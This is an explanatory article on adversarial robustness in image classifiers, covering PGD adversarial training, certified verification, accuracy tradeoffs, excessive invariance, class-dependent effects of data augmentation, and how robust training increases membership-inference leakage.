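# How adversarial robustness can harm privacy and increase bias

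## What does it mean for a model to be robust to changes in its input?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to make it fail. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually obtain robustness by training a network on images that an attack has already altered. This training makes the network harder to fool, but it can also leak information about people whose data is in the training set, counteract the changes people make to their photographs to avoid recognition, and lower accuracy more for some categories or groups than for others.

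### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that virtually any image a network classifies correctly can be changed this way without a person noticing. Random noise fools the same networks only when there is a great deal of it. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. The border of a region is far from a typical image in most directions but very close in a few, and an attacker searches for those few.

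To measure robustness, researchers first decide which changes to allow. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) assigns each image x a set S of allowed changes δ. Usually, S contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common choice is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker with this budget can raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 values at once. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

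The budget is a rough stand-in for whether the changed picture looks the same to a person. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that resisting changes within the budget is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For example, a real attacker could rotate the picture, which changes many pixel values by far more than eight levels.

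### What robustness is for

The main reason to want robustness is security. Mądry and colleagues noted that classifiers had entered security-critical systems, including vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection. Somebody often stands to gain from a wrong answer in these settings, a problem that spam filters faced earlier. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where it takes the form of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). Researchers have no agreed counterpart to ε for these attacks, since almost any text might be an attack.

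Robustness is also useful when there is no attacker. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists interpretability and transfer learning (reusing a network trained for one task as the starting point for another) among its applications. On interpretability, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues mapped which pixels most affect a network's loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The maps from robust networks matched what people see in a picture much better than those from ordinary networks. The researchers reason that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should end up closer to human vision. However, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examines robust ImageNet classifiers, argues that a model can resist attacks without sorting images as people do.

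### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make a loss L small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case changed versions of its training inputs, with the original labels kept. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over changes:

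> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimum outside them represents training. If the maximum loss for an image is small, no change from the set S can fool the network on that image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The method begins with a random change inside the budget, which gives a starting image x′, and then repeats one step several times:

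> new x′ = project( x′ + α · sign( gradient of L with respect to x′ ) )

The gradient has one entry for each pixel value. The entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss. Taking the sign keeps only the entry's direction, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection then pulls back any value that has left its permitted range.

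Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With those settings, a red value of 120 in a photograph of a cat can range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 127. If its gradient entry is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. If the entry is negative, the step takes it to 125. The other 3,071 values move in the same step, and the program then computes a new gradient at the changed image. Ten steps of two levels can move a value by 20 levels, enough to cross its whole 16-level range. After the last step, the program updates θ on the resulting image, still labeled "cat". Bartoldson and colleagues count nine times as much computation for each of these training iterations as for an ordinary one.

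PGD searches for the worst case but can miss it. To see by how much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked images correctly, a strong result in 2017.

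### Tested and proved robustness

A network that withstands PGD may still fail against a stronger attack. This has happened often. Tsipras and colleagues noted in 2018 that later work had already shown many proposed defences to be ineffective. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore tests its models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's internals and the rest only its outputs. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations, finding failures that the defences' designers had missed.

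Verification replaces the search with a proof. A verifier takes the score that the network gives the correct class, subtracts the score of each rival class, and works out how small that difference can become anywhere in S. If every difference stays positive, no allowed change can alter the answer, even one found by an attack invented later. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the exact problem is NP-complete, and that the time verifiers need grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. A faster method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε and calculates the range of outputs layer by layer. The final ranges cover every output the network could produce but usually also many it could not, so a robust network can fail the check.

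Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 73.55% of unchanged images correctly and 41.99% of images under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. They then trained a second network of the same design with a loss that includes the interval bounds. The verifier could prove robustness for 35.84% of images, but accuracy on unchanged images fell to 53.69%. A specialised architecture from earlier work raises the proved share to 40.39%. Verifiers can thus prove robustness at this budget for a minority of images, but with a loss of accuracy that few developers would accept in a product.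 Researchers report the proved share separately, as certified accuracy.

### The tension between clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed within the budget, and the term normally refers to accuracy measured by testing. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy and usually lowers clean accuracy.

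Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which the conflict is provable. The label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time. The remaining features are mostly noise, but each is weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. The sign of any one of them matches the label about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, and a classifier trained purely for accuracy will rely on it.

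An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can push each faint feature against the label. This moves the mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same push is too small to flip the 95% feature, whose values are +1 and −1. The faint features are examples of non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

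Under the theorem, a classifier with a clean error rate of at most e has robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reliable feature is right. For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

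Photographs may not resemble this task. People recognise objects accurately and are hard to fool with small pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues argue that present networks may still get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, and will lose it when adversarial training removes those features. Their experiments fit that account reasonably well. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added data, the improvement shrank and then became a loss.

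In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the loss across all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench lists in four settings. The table shows three of these settings, and its last column compares robust models with published results for ordinarily trained models of exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | Average clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
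|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 is the CIFAR task with 100 classes. Some of the best ordinary models used enormous outside image collections, so the last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost by making a model robust. Some of that loss came from immature methods. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. Accuracy is much lower on smaller networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that a well-known 2020 method gives an 18-layer network 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100.

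Progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024, and in early 2025 Rando and colleagues described even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. Larger networks and more data seem unlikely to solve it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. People in a small study also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed about one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Training a network to keep its answer on such pictures produces excessive invariance, which means that its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

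### Robustness as a dual-use property

A model is robust to a change in its input if its output stays the same when the input changes in that way. This property, called invariance, can both protect a system and hurt people. For example, making a face-recognition network invariant to small pixel changes can stop a fraudster from passing as somebody else, but it may also let the network identify a private person who altered a photograph to avoid being recognized. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these cases because it includes images, labels and a set of allowed changes, but no term for who makes a change or why.

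Researchers were slow to study such side effects, partly because they specialised in separate areas. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) observed in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that security and privacy specialists had typically worked apart, so nobody knew whether a defence in one area would cause harm in the other.

The harms concern privacy and equal treatment. People lose privacy when an attacker can learn from a model what was in its training data, or when a system recognises them despite the steps they took to prevent it. Membership inference is an attack of the first kind, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Robust training can also treat people unequally if it lowers accuracy or improves protection more for some of the categories a model predicts, or some of the groups it serves, than for others.

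## Can a model be trained to ignore differences that matter?

Adversarial training assumes that any change within the perturbation budget leaves the correct label unchanged. Where that assumption is false, the training produces excessive invariance, meaning that the model ignores differences that matter. Experiments on handwritten digits show this clearly, but the evidence from photographs is mixed. Data augmentation, a far more common way to make a network ignore certain changes, can also lower accuracy for some classes while raising the average.

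### How a distance limit can cover a change of label

Picture A might show a 3 and picture B a 5, both in greyscale with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If no pixel differs between them by more than 0.2 and the perturbation budget is 0.3, B is an allowed change to A. Adversarial training on A then pushes the network to answer "3" for every picture within the budget, including B.

If the training set also contained B, labeled "5", the network could not meet both requirements and its loss would stay high. But often neither the training set nor the test set contains anything like B. The network can then reach high clean and robust accuracy while misclassifying B.

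A budget of 0.1 would solve the problem for this pair. But suppose picture C also shows a 3, shifted slightly to the left, so that some of its pixels differ from A's by 0.9. A budget large enough to cover C also covers B, and a budget that excludes B leaves the network free to get C wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this as a misalignment between the distance measure and the "oracle", meaning whoever decides the correct label (in practice, a group of people). They define a threshold for each picture x:

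> ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label

For a picture x, ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label. If a network classifies x correctly and gives the same answer for every change up to a larger size ε, it must be wrong about at least one of the changed pictures. The threshold ε*(x) varies from picture to picture, but adversarial training normally uses the same ε for all of them.

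*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case: a network that rounds every pixel in an image of a digit to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before classifying it. Most pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding does little harm to accuracy and cancels most changes smaller than 0.5. But it also erases grey strokes. An attacker can add strokes slightly below half brightness that make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, and the rounded image will be the same as before.

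### Excessive invariance in ordinary networks

Networks without adversarial training also ignore differences that people consider decisive. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards, from output to picture. It outputs class scores and a remainder that plays no role in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An approximate version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network. The experiment set no perturbation budget and had no panel of people label the pictures, so it shows that networks can miss decisive changes, but not how often a small change would be decisive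 and still be missed.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Once a network has enough evidence to predict the label, using more of the evidence barely lowers this loss. To demonstrate this, they took MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, and added to each picture one pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures, but it misclassified 73.80% of the test pictures when the pixel was removed, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit. A modified loss, which penalises label information left in the outputs not used for classification, cut the reversible network's error rate from 57.09% to 34.73%.

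### Robust networks and human labels

The 2019 and 2020 studies, by the same five researchers, tested whether robust training makes this worse. They used MNIST, the only image collection on which networks could then withstand large changes. Tramèr and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 or 0.4, roughly ten times the 8/255 limit that is standard for CIFAR-10. In a separate test, they limited the number of pixels that could change, and the successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

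For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for pictures of other digits, shifted or rotated them slightly, picked a close match and moved the original toward it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labeled 100 pictures, half of them unmodified. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21 digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on 37 when the limit was 0.4, and on 55 when it changed only a few pixels. At the 0.4 limit, 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

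The researchers then ran several networks on the pictures where people had switched their answer. The table shows how often three of the networks gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a defence that rounds pixels to black or white.

| Change to the digit | Undefended network | Adversarially trained, budget 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
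| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The undefended network missed many real changes, and the robust networks missed more. Only the middle row falls within the budget of the adversarially trained network. Its result is based on few pictures and also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 study, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different undefended network, which missed every successful change at 0.3, as the adversarially trained network did. When only a few pixels changed, that undefended network did slightly worse than two of the robust networks.

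Tramèr and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, in which they kept the training method the same and varied the budget from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less as the budget rose, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The effect extended to changes larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 missed more changes of size 0.3 than an undefended network did.

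Proved robustness does not help, because a verifier proves that the answer stays the same but cannot check whether it should. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that the original label was correct for every picture within the budget.

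Standard tests miss these errors because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. The dataset's makers centred and straightened them, so few have odd but readable shapes. As a result, some crude features predict the label well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to the image barely affect it, but it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. A network can rely on such a feature and still be accurate and robust on the test set.

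### Evidence from photographs

Small changes can alter the meaning of photographs too. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. They also point out that some CIFAR-10 defences tried to resist changes of up to 32/255, which is large enough to turn one class into another.

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked 10,000 test images at the standard budget of 8/255, and their best network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 relabeled those 2,629 images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. On 39% of the 727, the network gave the same new answer as most of the people, but the benchmark still counted these answers as errors. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

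The study does not measure how invariant the network already was. Excessive invariance would show up among the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept its answer, but the researchers assumed that people would still accept the original labels for those images. They did find early signs that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels. If so, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 includes some mislabeled images, though nobody has measured how much this affects the finished network.

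In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues moved an ImageNet photograph of a goose step by step toward one of a terrier, choosing each step so that the network stayed confident in "goose". Both ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) networks still classified the final picture as a goose, though it looked like the terrier. The team repeated this with about 1,000 photographs, then mixed each original with pairs of its altered versions. Over these mixtures, average confidence in the original class was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for a robust one. DeiT, a network of a different design, showed the reverse, with 0.68 for the ordinary version and 0.59 for the robust one. The robust networks' final pictures also kept more traces of the original photograph. The team measured image similarity numerically and collected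 no human labels.

Two later studies suggest that robust networks perceive images more like people do in some ways. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, though even the best network remained far from human perception. Robust networks are usually less confident overall, which may explain part of the difference. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that the changes robust networks ignore are, on average, easier to interpret than those an ordinary ResNet-50 ignores.

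These findings are compatible with the MNIST results, because a network can reject more meaningless noise than before and still ignore a small change that matters. But they make it doubtful that robust networks are worse at detecting meaningful changes in general. No study has repeated the MNIST test on photographs, with changes that stay within the perturbation budget and a panel of people to label the altered images.

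### Classes that lose accuracy from data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image while keeping the label. A random crop, the most common kind for photographs, cuts out part of the picture (which can be as little as 8% of the area) and enlarges it to full size. The network learns to give the same answer whichever part it receives, which is useful if every part still shows the object.

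In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes, 20 for each setting. Smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they tested trained networks on altered images, some classes remained recognisable with only 8% of the picture left, while others started to lose information at about half. They found the same pattern when they changed colours or blanked out part of the image. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that blend two images.

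Large losses were rare. In a statistical test, random crops failed to improve accuracy for 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50 and for 1% or fewer in two newer designs. Causes other than invariance are also possible. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, failed to help 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50, even though it does not train the network to ignore any particular change.

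Part of the damage came from ImageNet's labels. ImageNet allows only one label per picture, even though some of its classes overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored networks using labels that allow several correct answers. The average loss for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. With these labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest cropping, so one of the most striking examples from 2022 was mostly a labeling problem.

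Real losses of more than 4 points remained in 37 classes. Kirichenko and colleagues traced them to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". After training on enough of these crops, the network labels photographs of wheels as "car". Of the confusions they examined, 53% were between similar things such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between things that often appear together, 16% were between nearly identical classes, and 10% were between unrelated things such as a bath towel and a pillow.

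### When a lost detail becomes bias

Suppose 95 of every 100 spider photographs show a common species and five show a rare one that differs only in a small marking. A network that ignores the marking is most accurate overall if it always names the common species, which makes it right 95% of the time but wrong about every rare spider. An invariance causes bias in this way when the ignored detail identifies a smaller class or group.

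There is some evidence that strong cropping is more likely to hurt classes with fewer training images. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer images than the rest, and Kirichenko and colleagues found 21% of them among the classes that strong cropping hurt most. Their lists of worst-affected classes hold at most 100 of the 1,000 classes, so the smaller classes appear at least twice as often as chance would suggest. The harm can also carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes, and found that random crops in the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This is only one class, and they did not check it for ambiguous labels.

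None of these experiments compared results by sex, age or skin colour, so applying the argument to groups of people is an inference. The experiments also do not show that excessive invariance causes the class gaps seen after adversarial training, or that it changes how much a network reveals about its training data. The inference about groups is reasonable where a group differs from the majority in exactly the features that training teaches a network to ignore, but somebody has to show that difference for each system.

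### Would better-chosen invariances avoid the problem?

One reply is that excessive invariance comes from a poor choice of allowed changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the pixel limit with a model of how images vary naturally. For example, to make a digit classifier ignore background colour, a developer trains it on the same digits with different backgrounds. Changing the background cannot change which digit a picture shows, so the label stays correct.

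The approach works for changes that a developer can describe and knows to be harmless. A complete solution would need a measure of distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a program could use it to classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labeled example.

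One partial solution is to rotate and shift the digits slightly, which doesn't alter the label, before adding the usual pixel changes during adversarial training. On MNIST, networks trained this way agreed with people more often than those trained on pixel changes alone. At large perturbation budgets, they still did worse than an undefended network.

A developer can adjust the strength of cropping for each class. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that it hurt, but this failed. The car and wheel example from Kirichenko and colleagues explains why. Leaving photographs of wheels uncropped does not remove the close-ups of wheels labeled "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted cropping for the classes that gained the most false positives.

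| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| None for classes that cropping hurts | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The cropping adjustment recovered almost half of the accuracy that the worst-affected classes had lost, with almost no loss in average accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) also reports that a training method based on a two-player game narrowed the gaps between classes on five datasets. Both methods reduce the harm, but the cropping adjustment relies on counting mistakes for each labeled class. If a dataset does not record which pictures belong to a smaller group, the developer cannot count the model's mistakes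 on that group or adjust the training to prevent them.

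## Does robust training reveal whose data a model was trained on?

Adversarial training usually makes it easier to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. In a 2019 experiment, an attacker guessing whether CIFAR-10 images had been used in training was right 57% of the time for an ordinary network and 76% for an adversarially trained one. Later work with a stronger attack confirmed the difference. But how much a robust network reveals depends heavily on the training method, and some reveal little more than ordinary networks.

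### What an attacker can learn

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a photograph or a medical file, and wants to know whether the developer used it to train the model. The answer can be sensitive if the people in the training set have something in common. Song and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its own records, where membership shows that a person was a patient there. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, mention medical studies, where membership can indicate that a person has the disease under study.

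Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe membership inference as a game with two worlds. In one, the developer trained the model on a dataset that includes a certain person's record, and in the other, on the same dataset without it. The attacker queries the model and guesses which world is real. General patterns, such as a link between smoking and lung disease, appear in both worlds, so a model can reveal them without exposing anyone in particular. Strobel and Shokri add that standards officials in the US and the data protection regulator in the UK list membership inference as a threat to training data.

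The simplest attack uses the model's confidence, which is the probability p it gives to the correct label. Training usually raises p more for records in the training set than for new records, so the attacker submits a record and guesses "member" if p is at least some threshold τ. An attacker can choose τ by training "shadow models" that imitate the target, because the attacker knows which records those models were trained on. Song and colleagues instead picked the τ that gave the most correct guesses, so their figures are the best this attack could achieve.

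They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, which means that random guessing would be right half the time. Their main measure is the membership advantage:

> membership advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%)

It is 0% for random guessing and 100% for an attacker who is always right.

### Why robust training makes members stand out

A developer wants the network's answer to be stable around every image, including new ones, but adversarial training can enforce stability only around the training images, and much of it does not carry over. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network that Song and colleagues tested classified 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. The gap on unchanged images was much smaller, with 99.99% accuracy on training images and 87.25% on test images.

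An attacker can infer membership directly from the robust generalisation gap. The attacker runs PGD on each image within the perturbation budget and guesses "member" if the network still gives the right label. The network still labels 96.08% of members correctly but misclassifies 53.39% of non-members, so the attack's average accuracy across the two groups is 74.7%. Song and colleagues instead used the network's confidence on the attacked image, which raised the accuracy slightly, to 75.67%.

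A second experiment measured how much each training image affects the network. Song and colleagues removed ten images, one from each class, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those images changed. They repeated this for 60 images in total. The changes were larger for the robust network than for the ordinary one. This makes sense because adversarial training also fits the network to slightly altered versions of each image, which gives that image more influence over the network.

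### The 2019 experiments in full

Song and colleagues tested six defences. Three are forms of adversarial training: the standard PGD method, a version that replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change, and TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. The other three, called verified defences, calculate a bound on the worst possible loss within the budget and train the network to reduce that bound. One is interval bound propagation, and the other two calculate the bound differently.

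The experiments used the Yale Face, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. Yale Face contains 2,414 greyscale photographs of 38 people in different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack on the PGD-trained network was 75.67% accurate, which gives a membership advantage of 2 × (75.67% − 50%) = 51.34%. The best attack on the undefended network was 57.43% accurate, an advantage of 14.86%. Robust training made the advantage about 3.5 times as large. The table gives the advantage of the most successful attack in each case.

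| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.70% | 14.24% | 14.86% |
| PGD adversarial training | 37.66% | 28.98% | 51.34% |
| Adversarial training with a distance penalty | 28.14% | 18.98% | 34.32% |
| TRADES | 31.18% | 17.66% | 34.16% |
| Verified, duality | 28.96% | 1.16% | not tested |
| Verified, abstract interpretation | 34.10% | 1.58% | not tested |
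| Verified, interval bound propagation | 52.10% | 5.34% | not tested |

All three forms of adversarial training increased leakage on every dataset. The verified defences increased it on faces, where interval bound propagation made the attacker's advantage about 4.5 times as large, but on clothing they leaked less than the ordinary network. Song and colleagues attribute this to the networks' poor fit to the clothing data. These networks classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly, so they behaved almost the same on images they had not been trained on.

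To check this explanation, the researchers trained one verified defence on only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, which are easier to fit than the full set. The network fitted them and leaked more about membership than an ordinary network trained on the same images, with an attack accuracy of up to 78.50% compared with 71.50%. The perturbation budgets were very small, at most 1.5/255. At the largest budget, the network began to fit its training images less well, and attack accuracy fell to 72.69%. The verified defences therefore protect membership only when they fail to fit the training data well.

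The effect also appeared outside image classification. Song and colleagues trained a network to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone motion sensors, and PGD adversarial training raised the membership advantage from 10.72% to 20.26%.

The robust CIFAR-10 network leaks more about membership in some classes than in others. In a more elaborate attack, the researchers pushed each image toward each of the nine wrong labels and trained a small classifier to guess from the network's responses whether the image was in the training set. The classifier was right for 90.57% of cats and 68.88% of cars. This comparison covers only the robust network, so it does not show whether adversarial training caused the difference.

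### Perturbation budget, network size and training time

Leakage rose with the perturbation budget, which sets the size of the neighbourhood around each training image. With budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the best membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 was right 66.54%, 72.43% and 75.67% of the time. Leakage also rose with the share of training images that the developers perturbed. When they perturbed half the images and left the rest unchanged, membership inference accuracy was 67.20%.

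The attacker does not need to know the exact training budget. On the face networks, trained with a budget of 8/255, the membership attack worked best with changes of 9/255 or 10/255.

Network size affects the leak because adversarial training in effect adds many extra training images, and a small network cannot fit them all. Song and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network had to be about four times as wide to fit its training data at a perturbation limit of 8/255 as at 2/255. As they enlarged the network, accuracy on attacked training images and membership leakage both rose. Following the usual advice to use a large network for robust training therefore tends to increase the leak.

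Training for too long also widens the robust generalisation gap. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, the longer they train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks got worse on attacked test images after a certain point, even as their loss on attacked training images kept falling. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% and then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

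The researchers call this robust overfitting. The best remedy was to stop training early, when the network did best on attacked images outside the training set. PGD training with early stopping matched the robustness of TRADES, which had looked like a substantial improvement. Early stopping should also reduce membership leakage, because the network has less time to fit its training images, but Rice and colleagues measured accuracy, not leakage.

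### When a robust network can leak less

The 2019 results might suggest that robustness always costs privacy. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that it does not, using a simple artificial task. Each record has a label of +1 or −1 and a number of features. Each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a mean of +μ or −μ, depending on the label. The measure of leakage is the loss gap, meaning the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. For a linear classifier trained on n records, the gap is a common factor multiplied by one of these expressions:

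> ordinary training: exp(−nμ²/2σ²)
>
> adversarial training: exp(−n(ε+μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(ε−μ)²/2σ²) − exp(−nμ²/2σ²)

With μ = σ = 1 and ten training records, the expression is about 0.007 for ordinary training and about 0.28, roughly 40 times as large, for adversarial training with ε = 0.5. With ε = 2, the second and third terms cancel, leaving almost nothing, so the robust classifier leaks far less than the ordinary one.

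In Hayes's solution, each feature's weight depends on whether the feature's average in the training set is above or below ε. That average is usually close to μ. If ε is also close to μ, a few records can decide which side of ε the average falls on, so the classifier reveals something about them. If ε is much larger than μ, the average is almost always below ε, whichever records are in the training set.

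This second case is of little practical use. The two classes' means are 2μ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2μ can turn a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. Hayes acknowledges that such altered records should get a different label. Training on them with the old label produces excessive invariance. For budgets below μ, the robust classifier leaks more once the training set passes a certain size, which is only two records in the example with ε = 0.5. More data shrinks the gap for both classifiers, but more slowly for the robust one.

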